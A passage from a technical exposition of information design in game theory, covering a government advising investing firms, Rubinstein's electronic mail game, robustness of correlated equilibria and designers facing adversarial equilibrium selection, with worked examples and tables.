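½(x + e) − ½b + ½re ≥ 0,

which means that b can be at most x + e + re.

If e = 0.1, the government wants r to be as large as possible, because each firm is more willing to invest when the other is likely to join it. But r can't be larger than b, since both firms can't invest more often than each of them does. They are equal when the firms always act together, which a public announcement achieves. The condition becomes b ≤ 0.65 + 0.1b, so b can reach 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72. (The same announcement also allows an equilibrium in which both firms ignore it.)

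If e = −0.05, the government wants r to be as small as possible. With r = 0, b can reach 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. To achieve this, the government tells both firms to invest when the state is good, and tosses a coin to choose which one to tell when the state is bad. A firm told to invest breaks even on average, because it earns 0.50 in the good state, which has probability two thirds, and loses 1 by investing alone in the bad state, which has probability one third.

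These messages have to be private. If the firms could compare them, they would realise that different messages mean the state is bad, and neither would invest.

The table below compares the highest possible b for three kinds of signal. In the middle column, when the state is bad, the government decides separately for each firm whether to recommend investing.

| | Same message to both | Independent messages | As little overlap as possible |
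|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| e = −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Independent messages are never the best choice in this table. Taneva (2019) proves a similar result in *Information Design*. In a class of symmetric games with two actions, messages that are independent in each state never do strictly better than every alternative.

In this example, the government wants the firms to act together or separately only because that makes "invest" easier to obey. A government with a different aim might make the opposite choice. Suppose it wants at least one firm to invest at all times. The coin-toss messages achieve this for e = 0.1 as well as for e = −0.05. A public announcement can't achieve it for e = 0.1, because with a public announcement both firms must stay out in at least 28% of bad states.

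Even a government that cares only about the firms' profits may want to withhold some information from them. Suppose e is zero, but each firm earns 2 whenever the other invests. This doesn't change what either firm wants to do, because neither controls the other's decision. If both know the state, they invest only when it is good and earn ½ × 2.55 = 1.275 each on average. If they also invest in 55% of bad states, each of those investments costs the investor 1 but earns the other firm 2, so the average rises to 1.55. If there were only one player and the government shared its interests, the government could do no better than to reveal everything.

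### Trying it on people

In *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023), 432 people played a version of the two-firm game. They knew how likely a computer was to give each recommendation in each state. When those probabilities satisfied the obedience conditions, participants followed between 78% and 90% of the recommendations that they should follow in theory. When the computer recommended investing in the bad state too often for obedience to hold, this share fell to 66%. Obedience is therefore a reasonable guide to what people do, but their behaviour changes much less sharply than the theory predicts.

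The prediction about public messages held up only partly. When investments were complements, public messages increased investment by 9 percentage points, which was more than predicted. When investments were substitutes, private messages should have had an advantage of about 4 points, but there was no significant difference.

Ziegler offers two explanations. Private messages are harder to reason about because players have to work out what their partner might have been told, and this made their choices less consistent. Players also invested less after receiving bad advice when their partner had not, but not after both had received the same bad advice.

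In a second experiment, with 360 people, some participants chose the odds themselves and earned more when others invested. Most often they chose odds that would leave the investors with almost no expected gain, and they underestimated how much this would discourage investment. The 0.72 and 0.50 limits also leave firms with nothing to gain from obeying, so a government that aimed for exactly those limits might not achieve them.

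### Real and imaginary designers

The government in this example is an *information designer*, someone who chooses what the players learn to influence what they do. Bergemann and Morris distinguish a literal use of this idea, in which such a person exists, from a metaphorical use, in which the analyst imagines one to find the limits of what could happen. In the literal use, 0.775 is the highest probability of investment that the government can achieve with one firm. In the metaphorical use, it is the highest probability of investment possible whatever the firm has learned from newspapers, consultants or rumours, even if nobody is trying to influence it.

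A real designer has to keep promises about how it will release information, and may not know what the players already know. For example, suppose the firm's research is right 60% of the time, but the government can't see the result and so can't adjust its advice to it. To get the firm to invest in every good state, the government has to convince it even when its research is unpromising, so it can recommend investing in at most 36.7% of bad states. The firm then invests 68% of the time overall, instead of the 77.5% possible when the government can see the result.

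A designer wouldn't gain by asking the firm about its research. Bergemann and Morris prove this for one player with two actions and two payoff states, but the designer can gain if the firm also has the option of a small investment. The analyst's limit is 77.5% in any case, because the firm's other sources of information might happen to be related to its research in the way needed to reach that limit.

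Some real designers have more power than the government does here, because they can also set the rules of the game. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) finds that a designer who controls both the rules and the information will often treat different cases alike, even when a designer who controlled only one would be wrong to do so.

Economists have long used imaginary designers to find the limits of what is possible. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied the best possible rules for bargaining between a buyer and a seller. Usually nobody can impose such rules, but their result gives an upper limit on what any way of bargaining can achieve.

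Bergemann and Morris, with Benjamin Brooks, apply the same idea to a monopolist who may know something about its customers. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and equal numbers of customers value it at 1, 2 and 3. A seller who can't tell them apart charges 2 and makes an average of 4/3 per customer, while customers gain an average of 1/3. A seller who knows each customer's value charges that amount and makes an average of 2 per customer, while customers gain nothing.

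With partial information, three limits are obvious. The seller can't make less than 4/3, because it could ignore what it knows. Customers can't lose, because they don't have to buy. And the two sides together can't gain more than 2, which is the average value of the product. The surprising result is that every combination within these limits is possible under some information the seller might have. For example, the seller might be able to sort customers into three groups:

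| Share of all customers | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Most profitable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | none | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | none | all | none | 2 |

The seller makes 4/3 on average with any of these prices. If it charges each group the lowest price listed, everyone buys and customers gain an average of 2/3, twice as much as when the seller knew nothing. If it charges the highest, customers gain nothing. So an analyst who doesn't know what the seller knows can't predict whether that information will help or harm customers.

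It is hard to imagine a real designer bringing about the best outcome for customers. A consumer organisation, for example, would have to know what the product was worth to each customer and then tell the seller only which group each one belonged to. But if it asked customers, they would have a reason to understate the product's value to them in the hope of a lower price.

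## The e-mail game and beliefs known only approximately

Even a close approximation of the players' beliefs may not be enough for an analyst to predict their behaviour. In the example given by Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, two players can know the payoff state, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels, and still behave as if they had never learned it.

### Why coordination never starts

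Each player chooses A or B. The payoffs depend on whether the state is a or b:

| | Both play A | Both play B | Playing B alone | Playing A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a (probability 0.7) | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| State b (probability 0.3) | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The players want to match the state, but B is risky because a player who chooses it alone loses 2. Playing A never leads to a loss.

Only player 1 learns the state. If the state is b, player 1's computer automatically e-mails player 2's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a small chance, say 1%, of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and chooses A or B.

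In state b, the computers send 100 messages on average before one gets lost. Yet the players never coordinate on B:

1. If player 1's computer has sent nothing, the state is a. A is then at least as good as B whatever player 2 does, and better if player 2 might play A. Player 1 plays A.
2. If player 2's computer has sent nothing, either the state is a (probability 0.7) or it is b and the first message got lost (probability 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003). Player 2 is therefore 99.6% sure that the state is a and that player 1 is playing A, and so plays A too.
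3. If player 1's computer has sent one message, the state is b. Either that message got lost (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case player 2 plays A. Playing B therefore earns at most 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2 = −0.51, while A earns 0.
4. If player 2's computer has sent one message, player 2 faces the same calculation. Either the confirmation got lost, in which case player 1 plays A, or player 1's reply to it did.

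The same argument applies for any number of messages. Playing B is worthwhile only if a player is at least two thirds sure that the other will play it, but each player always thinks their own last message was slightly more likely than not to have been lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses the same induction with a probability of 0.49 for the second state and payoffs twice as large.

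Step 1 relies on player 1 playing A in state a. In another equilibrium, both players always play B, even in state a, because a player loses nothing by choosing B there if the other player also chooses it. The messages make no difference in that equilibrium either.

The confirmations prevent the players from coordinating on B. If the computers sent only the first message, player 1 would be 99% sure in state b that it had arrived. If player 2 played B after receiving it, player 1's expected payoff from playing B would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, so the two could coordinate almost perfectly. With confirmations, each player also has to consider what the other will infer from a missing reply.

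*Faulty Communication* shows that the problem with Rubinstein's two computers persists when the timing of messages is more realistic, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

### What BCE allows in the same game

Rubinstein's result is about one information structure. The calculation below, which is not in his paper, finds what the players could do under any information structure, with the same payoffs and prior. A player who switches from A to B gains the following:

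| | If the other plays A | If the other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| State a | −3 | 0 |
| State b | −2 | 1 |

Suppose first that the mediator always recommends the same action to both players. A player told to play A would lose 2 or 3 by switching. A player told to play B would gain nothing by switching in state a and would lose 1 in state b. Both players therefore obey, however often the mediator recommends each action in each state. They might always play A, as in the e-mail game. Each player's average payoff could be anything from 0, if they always coordinate on the wrong action, to 1, if they always match the state.

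Mismatched actions are much more restricted. Let J be the probability that the state is b and both play B, and let Dₐ and D_b be the probabilities of a mismatch in each state. In every mismatch, exactly one player has heard "B". Adding up the two players' obedience conditions for "B" therefore gives

2J ≥ 3Dₐ + 2D_b.

State b has probability 0.3, so J is at most 0.3 − D_b, and therefore 3Dₐ + 4D_b ≤ 0.6. The total probability of a mismatch is at most 0.20, which is reached when all the mismatches happen in state a.

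This limit is exact. Suppose that both players hear "B" whenever the state is b, and that when the state is a, there is a two-sevenths chance that one player, chosen at random, hears "B" as a false alarm. A player who hears "B" is then 75% sure that the state is b and that the other player has heard it too. Playing B instead of A gains 1 in that case and loses 3 after a false alarm, so the player breaks even on average.

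Now suppose the analyst learns that player 1 always knows the state, as in Rubinstein's story. Player 1 then never plays B alone in state a. Let x be the probability that player 2 does so. In state b, let y be the probability that player 1 plays B alone, and z the probability that player 2 does. Three conditions matter:

- J ≥ 2y, so that player 1 obeys "B" in state b.
- J ≥ 3x + 2z, so that player 2 obeys "B".
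- J + y + z ≤ 0.3, because state b has probability 0.3.

Adding these with weights of 2/9, 1/3 and 5/9 shows that x + y + z is at most 1/6, so the limit on mismatches falls from 0.20 to about 0.167. This limit is reached when player 1 always matches the state, while player 2 misses the news a third of the time when the state is b and gets a false alarm about 10% of the time when the state is a.

Even with this extra knowledge, the analyst can't predict which action the players will coordinate on, because any combination of joint A and joint B is possible in each state.

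A fee for playing B would gradually change this. With a fee of up to 0.3, the players might still always play B. With a fee of 0.5, they can both play B in state a only if they do so at least as often in state b, so the probability that they both play B in state a is at most 0.3. With a fee above 1, A is dominant, meaning it is better in both states whatever the other player does, so the only BCE is for both players always to play A, regardless of their beliefs.

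The same action must be dominant in every state for the prediction to be unique whatever the players know. In the beach game, going was dominant on hot days and staying home was dominant on wet days, so the prediction was unique only when the sellers were known to have seen a perfect forecast.

### Many levels of belief are not enough

An analyst who finds the BCE set too large may want to add what they know about the players' beliefs. Suppose they know what each player believes about the payoffs, what each believes about the other's beliefs, and so on for the first 50 levels. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show how little this may help by running the e-mail game in two directions.

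In this version of the e-mail game, two players decide whether to attack. Attacking together earns each player θ, attacking alone earns θ − 1, and not attacking earns nothing. If θ is 0.4, a player should attack only if they are at least 60% sure that the other will. When θ is 0.4, the players' computers exchange messages, and each message gets lost half the time. A player whose last message went unanswered thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the message, rather than the reply, got lost.

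In the first story, the other possible value of θ is −0.4, at which attacking is never worthwhile. Player 1 doesn't attack after learning that θ is −0.4, and player 2 doesn't attack without a message. It follows, one type at a time, that no type attacks, as in Rubinstein's game. In the second story, the other possible value is 1.2, at which attacking is always worthwhile. Player 1 attacks at that value, so a player 2 without a message also attacks. A player 1 whose computer has sent one message is two-thirds sure that player 2 will attack, which is above the 60% threshold, so this type attacks too. Continuing in the same way, every type attacks.

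In both stories, players who have exchanged 50 messages know that θ is 0.4, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for about 50 levels. But their only rational choice is to hold back in the first story and to attack in the second. An analyst who had measured only those levels couldn't tell the two stories apart.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens in general. An action is *rationalizable* for a type if it survives repeated deletion of actions that could not be best given what that type believes. Take any type in a model with finitely many types, and any of its rationalizable actions. For any chosen level of beliefs, there is a second type whose beliefs up to that level are almost exactly the same, but for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The only predictions that are safe from small errors about beliefs are therefore those that hold for all rationalizable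 outcomes. A rule for choosing among these outcomes, such as picking the one that is best for everyone, adds no safe predictions.

The proof assumes that every action is dominant for some possible payoffs. Penta (2013) objects that this test is often unnecessarily demanding because it drops all common knowledge about payoffs. For example, an analyst may be confident that no bidder in an auction would enjoy losing money.

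BCE predictions can still fail in these stories, because BCE keeps the prior over payoff states fixed. If the analyst's basic game contains only θ = 0.4, the limits BCE places on behaviour need not hold in the second story, where θ = 1.2 has prior probability one half.

### When the payoffs are almost certainly right

Missing an event of probability one half is a large mistake. *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) considers a much smaller one. The analyst describes a game with known payoffs. In the real game, with probability 1 − ε, the payoffs are as described and every player knows their own. Otherwise the payoffs may be anything, and the players may have any signals about which case they are in.

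An equilibrium of the analyst's game is *robust* if every real game of this kind has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour, as long as ε is small enough. Behaviour here means how often, on average, the players choose each combination of actions.

A single equilibrium can fail this test, but the whole set of correlated equilibria is fairly robust. Kajii and Morris show that if the payoffs differ from the description with probability ε, any equilibrium of the real game nearly satisfies the obedience conditions of the described game. If the described payoffs always applied, a player who always replaced one action with another would gain at most ε times the range of those payoffs. For example, suppose an analyst is sure that Rubinstein's players are in state b. In a correlated equilibrium, their actions then differ at most 44.4% of the time. If there is a 1% chance that the payoffs are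 something else, each obedience condition may fail by up to 0.03, since the described payoffs range from −2 to 1, and the limit rises to at most 46.5%.

Therefore, if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust. Matching pennies is an example. One player wants the two coins to match, the other wants them to differ, and in the only equilibrium both choose heads or tails at random.

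Having only one *Nash* equilibrium is not enough. Kajii and Morris demonstrate this with a three-player game in which each player chooses heads, tails or "safe". Player 1 tries to differ from player 3, player 3 from player 2, and player 2 from player 1. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if the player they are trying to differ from chose the opposite side, −1 if that player chose the same side, and 0 if that player chose "safe". Choosing "safe" always earns ¼. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses "safe", and any player who deviated alone would do strictly worse.

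Now suppose that in some very unlikely cases, player 3 has a reason to choose heads regardless of what the others do, and player 1 can't rule these cases out. At one of player 1's signals, the chance that player 3 is choosing heads is at least two-thirds. Tails is player 1's best choice when that chance is above 5/8, so player 1 chooses it. At another signal, player 2 then believes there is at least a two-thirds chance that player 1 is choosing tails, and so chooses heads. The same reasoning continues around the circle, so nobody ever plays safe, however unlikely the original cases were.

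As those cases become rarer, behaviour approaches a pattern in which the six combinations other than three heads or three tails are equally likely. Each player then earns ⅓ on average, which is more than they would earn by playing safe. This pattern is a correlated equilibrium of the original game, so an analyst who computed all of them would have found it.

Suppose each player i is willing to play their part in an equilibrium if they are at least pᵢ sure that everyone else will play theirs. Kajii and Morris also show that the equilibrium is robust if the pᵢ add up to less than 1. In state b of the e-mail game, a player is willing to play A if the other plays it with probability at least 1/3. The pᵢ for A therefore add up to 2/3, so the equilibrium in which both play A is robust. For B they add up to 4/3, and the equilibrium in which both play B isn't robust.

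The reason for the condition is a link between the probability of an event and what players believe about it. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. Let E be the event that the payoffs are as described and every player knows their own. If each player i has a threshold pᵢ, the probability that E is common belief at those thresholds is at least

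1 − (1 − P(E)) × (1 − min pᵢ)/(1 − Σpᵢ).

For A, the last fraction is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. If the payoffs are those of state b with probability 99%, that fact is common ⅓-belief with probability at least 98%, so there is an equilibrium in which both play A at least 98% of the time. There is no such guarantee when the thresholds add up to 1 or more, because an event can then be almost certain and still never be common belief at those thresholds.

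In a game with two players and two actions, there is almost always exactly one robust equilibrium. If there are two equilibria in which neither player randomises, the robust one is the *risk-dominant* one. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium where both players choose the action that is best for someone who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. The test is harder to pass with more players, because the thresholds must still add up to less than 1. With ten identical players, each would have to be willing to take part even when less than 10% sure that all the others will.

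These failures occur only with long chains of signals. If the number of possible situations has a fixed limit, every equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers their own action is robust. Kajii and Morris's finite version of the three-player game requires more than 200 situations when the unusual payoffs have a probability of 1%. People would have to reason through a great many steps to behave this way, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

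### How close two information structures must be

The e-mail game shows that agreement on many levels of belief is too weak a test of whether two information structures are alike. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* gives the right test, under which two information structures are close if, with high probability under each of them, it is *approximate common knowledge* that the players' beliefs are close to beliefs that can arise under both. Approximate common knowledge means common p-belief with p close to 1.

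The two versions of the e-mail game illustrate the difference when each is compared with a public announcement of the state. If the computers send only the first message, player 1 is 99% sure in state b that player 2 has received it. If player 2 receives it, player 2 is certain of the state and of what player 1 knows. If not, player 2 is 99.6% sure that the state is a. The players therefore have approximate common knowledge of the state unless the message gets lost. This happens with a probability of only 0.003, so this version is close to a public announcement.

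With confirmations, the state never becomes approximate common knowledge, even if messages almost never get lost. Suppose it did after some number of messages. A player who has only just reached that number thinks it more likely than not that the other player hasn't. We would have to exclude that number, but then a player at the next number has the same doubt, and so on until every number is excluded.

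The paper proves that if two information structures are close in this sense, then in every basic game with the same payoff states, every equilibrium outcome under one is close to an approximate equilibrium outcome under the other. It also proves that no more lenient definition of closeness would guarantee this, because two structures that are not close lead to different outcomes in some game.

That game rewards players for reporting their beliefs accurately, up to some level, and also has them choose between two actions like Rubinstein's A and B. One action is dominant for players who report beliefs that can arise under only one of the structures. Under that structure, the action spreads from them to other players, which needn't happen under the other structure. One can therefore build a coordination problem like Rubinstein's around any difference in beliefs that matters.

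Earlier papers had reached similar conditions in narrower settings, including *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games*, by Kajii and Morris, and an even earlier paper by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. These two papers described information differently, and it was unclear whether their notions of closeness agreed. Kambhampati (2025), in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge*, proved that they do, provided the types are labelled suitably.

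A *simple* information structure has finitely many types, and no two types of the same player have the same belief about the payoff state. The e-mail game's structure is not simple, because player 1 is certain of state b both after one message and after fifty. Under the new definition, every information structure has simple structures arbitrarily close to it. Someone choosing what players should learn can therefore consider only simple structures and lose almost nothing.

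### Belief-invariant BCE

Even an analyst who knew every level of the players' beliefs might not know everything that affects their behaviour, because the players might also have signals like the red and green cards in the beach game. A *belief-invariant* BCE allows for signals of this kind and no others. It is a BCE in which the probability that a player of type tᵢ hears a given recommendation,

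σᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ),

is the same whatever the payoff state and the other players' types.

This makes a large difference in the e-mail game. Suppose the analyst knows that the players have Rubinstein's messages. In an ordinary BCE, the players might also hear a public announcement of the state, and could then play B whenever the state is b. In a belief-invariant BCE, a player whose computer has sent a message must still think it more likely than not that their last message was lost, whatever recommendation they hear. Rubinstein's induction therefore still works, and if player 1 plays A in state a, both players always play A.

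In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Takashi Ui extend the Kajii–Morris test to games in which the players are uncertain about the payoff state. The analyst knows the players' beliefs only approximately and doesn't know what irrelevant signals they may have. A set of belief-invariant BCEs is robust if every game that is consistent with what the analyst knows has a belief-invariant BCE close to one in the set.

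The main example shows why ordinary equilibrium isn't enough. Two players each choose left or right. Both get 1 if their choices are the same in the "match" state or different in the "differ" state, and 0 otherwise. The states are equally likely, and neither player has any information about which one holds. Each player then expects ½ whatever they both do, so any pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

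The game now has a third state, with small probability ε, in which player 1 always prefers left and player 2 wants to choose a different action from player 1. A number n is drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, …, with each number slightly less likely than the one before. Player 1 can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and player 2 can't tell 0 from 1 or 2 from 3, and so on.

| n | State | Player 1 | Player 2 |
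|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Third state | Left | Right |
| 1 | Match | Right | Right |
| 2 | Differ | Right | Left |
| 3 | Match | Left | Left |
| 4 | Differ | Left | Right |

At n = 0, player 1 chooses left. Player 2 can't distinguish 0 from 1, but 0 is slightly more likely, so player 2 chooses right in both cases. Player 1 can't distinguish 1 from 2, but 1 is slightly more likely. At 1, the state is "match" and player 2 chooses right, so player 1 chooses right at both 1 and 2. The rest of the table follows by the same reasoning, and the pattern repeats every four numbers.

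This time the chain produces perfect coordination, although each player remains almost completely uncertain whether the state is "match" or "differ". As ε shrinks, the players' beliefs approach those in the original game, where they had no information. But their behaviour approaches something that independent choices couldn't produce there, since those succeed only half the time. This limiting behaviour is a belief-invariant BCE, produced by signals like the red and green cards. No ordinary equilibrium of the original game is robust, because none resembles an equilibrium of this nearby game.

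### Finding robust outcomes with potentials

Checking every nearby game would be impossible, so Morris and Ui look for a function that identifies a robust outcome directly. A *potential* is a single function v(a, θ) that changes by the same amount as any player's payoff when only that player changes their action. If a game has a potential, the belief-invariant BCEs that maximise its expected value form a robust set.

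In the left-right game, both players always get the same payoff, so that payoff is itself a potential. Its highest possible average is 1, which requires the players to succeed every time. Belief invariance requires each player to choose left with the same probability in both states. If player 1 chooses left with probability p, player 2 must choose left with probability p to succeed in the "match" state and 1 − p to succeed in the "differ" state. These are equal only if p is ½, so exactly one belief-invariant BCE achieves this average, and it is robust.

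The e-mail game has a potential too. Setting it to zero when both players choose A, and adding up the gains from switching to B, gives these values:

| | Both play A | One plays B | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| State b | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Both players choosing A has the highest value in both states, so always playing A is robust whatever information structure the analyst started from, including one in which a public announcement tells both players the state. With such an announcement, there is also an equilibrium in which both play B in state b. That equilibrium isn't robust, because the e-mail game with very reliable messages counts as a nearby game and has no similar equilibrium.

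The result depends on how much a player loses by playing B alone. If the loss were 0.5 instead of 2, the potential in state b would be 0 when both play A and 0.5 when both play B. The robust outcome after a public announcement would then be for both players to match the state. Rubinstein's induction would also fail, because a player would be willing to play B even if the probability that the other would play B were only one third.

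In the left-right game, the robust outcome needed correlated signals, but in the e-mail game it is an ordinary equilibrium. Morris and Ui prove that the robust outcome is an ordinary equilibrium whenever a game has a potential, the actions are strategic complements, and only one Bayes Nash equilibrium maximizes the potential's expected value.

Many games have no potential. A *generalized potential* assigns values to sets of actions, and the mediator may recommend a set instead of a single action, so a player might hear "play A" or "play whichever you like". If a set maximizes the generalized potential's expected value under some belief, at least one action in that set must be a best choice for the player under the same belief. Morris and Ui's main theorem is that the belief-invariant BCEs whose recommended sets maximize the generalized potential's expected value are robust.

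Every game has a generalized potential, but it may be uninformative. If the mediator always tells each player to choose any action they like, the condition holds automatically, and the theorem shows only that the set of all belief-invariant BCEs is robust. The theorem is more informative when the recommendations can be narrower. The most precise result is for two-action games with strategic complements. Apart from exceptional payoffs, always playing a given action is robust for every prior and every set of types if and only if a generalized potential singles out that action in every payoff state.

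## When the players may settle on the worst equilibrium

Suppose the council wants Ana's van at the beach every day, and neither seller has a forecast. A mediator could tell Ana to go and Ben to stay home every day, and both would be willing to obey. But a message that never changes carries no information, so the sellers might ignore it and settle on the equilibrium in which Ben goes every day and Ana stays home.

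The council has found an outcome that could occur, but not a way to make it occur, because the same signals also allow other equilibria. An analyst who only wants to know what is possible can ignore those equilibria, but someone who hands out signals to get a particular result has to consider them.

The most cautious designer assumes *adversarial selection*, meaning that the players settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the designer. Bergemann and Morris set this problem beside the usual one. If C is a rule for sending messages, b an equilibrium under that rule and V the designer's expected payoff, the two problems are

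max_C max_b V(C, b) and max_C min_b V(C, b).

The solution to the left-hand problem is the designer's favourite BCE. The right-hand problem can have a much lower value. In one of their examples, two firms earn x = 0.5 each if both invest, and a firm that invests alone loses 1. There is a 1% chance that firm 1 profits from investing whatever firm 2 does, and only firm 1 knows whether this is the case. The designer wants at least one firm to invest. With no further information, there is an equilibrium in which both firms always invest. But in the worst equilibrium, even the best signals can't raise the probability of investment above 0.01/(1 − x), or 2%. If x were above 1, suitable signals could guarantee that both firms always invest.

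### Leaders and followers

Under adversarial selection, the designer may need to tell players more than what to do. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, gives an example with two players who each choose left or right. Separate coin tosses decide which action is each player's "target", and a third toss makes one player the leader and the other the follower. The players don't see the tosses, but the designer's signals can depend on them. The leader's payoff comes first:

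| | Follower chooses target | Follower chooses other action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses target | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Leader chooses other action | −1, −2 | −1, 1 |

The leader does best by choosing the target, whatever the follower does. The follower wants to choose the target if the leader does, and the other action otherwise. Suppose the designer gets 1 if both choose their targets, 0 if neither does, and −½ if only one does.

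To get 1, the designer can recommend each player's target. The players then know their targets but not their roles, so they average over the two roles:

| | Player 2 obeys | Player 2 does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 obeys | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Player 1 does the opposite | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Obeying is an equilibrium, and so is doing the opposite. A player who expects the other to disobey would lose 1 by disobeying as the leader and gain 3 as the follower, for an average gain of 1. In other equilibria, each player obeys half the time. The designer gets 0 on average in every equilibrium except the obedient one.

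If the designer also announces who leads, the leader chooses the target and the follower, knowing this, does the same. This is the only equilibrium, so the designer gets 1 for certain.

The usual simplification replaces each signal with the action it leads to, so "your target is left and you lead" and "your target is left and you follow" both become "choose left". The good equilibrium remains, but the simplified message removes the leader's certainty, which had ruled out the bad equilibrium.

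### When recommendations are enough

A designer facing several possible equilibria needs a way to value the whole set. Whitmeyer allows any rule that gives a value between the worst and the best equilibrium payoff and changes continuously with the payoffs. Whitmeyer proves that obedient recommendations are as good as any other signals in every game of incomplete information if and only if the rule always gives the best payoff.

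Even slight pessimism breaks the equivalence. A designer who gives the worst equilibrium a weight of 10% values the recommendations above at 0.9 and the version that also announces the roles at 1. No other set of recommendations makes up the difference, because any that come close to producing the good outcome also have an equilibrium close to the bad one.

The same is true when a designer sets the rules of a game, such as an auction, and wants to simplify them by asking players only to report their types. Whitmeyer (2026) shows in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that this simplification is guaranteed to work only if the designer assumes that the best equilibrium will occur.

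Under complete information, by contrast, everyone knows the payoffs and signals serve only to coordinate. A completely pessimistic designer then does no worse by using recommendations. Players can always ignore their signals and play any Nash equilibrium of the game, so no signals can make the worst case better than the worst Nash equilibrium. The designer can match that outcome by drawing each player's recommendation independently, with the probabilities from that equilibrium.

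Designers between the two extremes may still lose something. Whitmeyer illustrates this with a game by Indrajit Ray, which is a variant of Chicken:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 4/3, 4/3 |

A driver wants to dare if the chance that the other dares is below 3/4. Suppose a mediator tells both drivers to dare with probability 1/8, and otherwise picks one of them at random to dare and tells the other to yield. It is an equilibrium for both drivers to obey, but it is also an equilibrium for both to do the opposite of what they hear. In the second equilibrium, a driver who hears "dare" knows there is a 7/9 chance that the other heard "yield" and will dare, so yielding is best. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other heard "dare" and will yield, so daring is best.

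The drivers never crash this way, and each gets an average payoff of 4.56, more than the 4.10 they get by obeying. A mediator who wants the drivers to obey can rule out the opposite outcome by giving each driver one of three signals instead of one of two.

Whitmeyer works out exactly which designers can rely on recommendations under complete information, assuming that a designer never values a set of equilibria less when the payoffs in it rise. If S is the set of equilibrium payoffs, the rule must have the form

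V(S) = max{min S, h(max S)},

where h is a continuous, increasing function that never exceeds its argument. For example, a designer might value the set at its worst payoff or at its best payoff minus 1, whichever is higher. An average of the best and the worst doesn't have this form, so a designer who uses one would do better with richer signals in some games.

### Sequential obedience

Finding what a designer can guarantee requires a stricter test than obedience. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) provides one for games with two actions and strategic complements.

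In their main example, investing costs firm 1 7 and firm 2 8. Each firm that invests gets back 3 if the other also invests, and a further 9 if the state is good. The good and bad states are equally likely, and staying out earns nothing. Investing therefore earns:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 alone | 2 | −7 |
| Firm 1 with firm 2 | 5 | −4 |
| Firm 2 alone | 1 | −8 |
| Firm 2 with firm 1 | 4 | −5 |

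The government wants as many firms as possible to invest. In its favourite BCE, it always tells firm 1 to invest, and it tells firm 2 to invest in every good state and in 80% of bad states. Firm 2 breaks even if it obeys, since ½ × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0, and firm 1 makes a small profit. On average, 1.9 firms invest.

With the same messages, however, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever invests, so the government may get no investors instead of the 1.9 it hopes for. Firm 1's message never changes, so firm 1 learns nothing from it and would lose 2.5 on average by investing alone. Firm 2 would lose 3 by investing alone after hearing "invest".

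*Sequential obedience* removes the optimism from the calculation. Suppose the government approaches the firms one at a time, in a random order that may depend on the state. Each firm knows the odds but not its own place in the order. It must gain on average from investing even if it expects only the firms approached before it to invest. In symbols, the condition for player i is

Σ ν(γ, θ) dᵢ(γ, θ) > 0,

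where ν(γ, θ) is the probability that the state is θ and the order is γ, and dᵢ(γ, θ) is what player i gains by investing if only the players before i in that order invest. The sum runs over the states and over all orders that include i. The order is an imaginary device, like the mediator, and a real government can send all its messages at the same time.

This is stricter than obedience because under sequential obedience only the firm that comes second can count on the 3 that each firm gets back when both invest, whereas under obedience both firms count on it.

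Adding the two firms' conditions gives a limit on how much investment the government can guarantee. When both invest, their gains add up to 6 in the good state (2 + 4 or 1 + 5, depending on the order) and to −12 in the bad state. A firm that invests alone in the bad state loses 7 or 8. Losses in the bad state are therefore at least 6 per investor, and the good state can offset at most ½ × 6 = 3. Bad states can add at most 3/6 = 0.5 to the average number of investors and good states at most 1, so the average cannot exceed 1.5.

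The government can get as close to this limit as it likes. It plans for both firms to invest whenever the state is good and slightly less than half the time when it is bad, and it puts firm 1 first in the order two-thirds of the time. Each firm's average gain is then 3 in the good state and −6 in the bad state. Firm 1's averages, for example, are ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 5 = 3 and −⅔ × 7 − ⅓ × 4 = −6. If p is the overall probability that the state is bad and both firms invest, each firm's condition is ½ × 3 − 6p > 0, so p must be below ¼.

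### How numbered tickets remove the bad equilibrium

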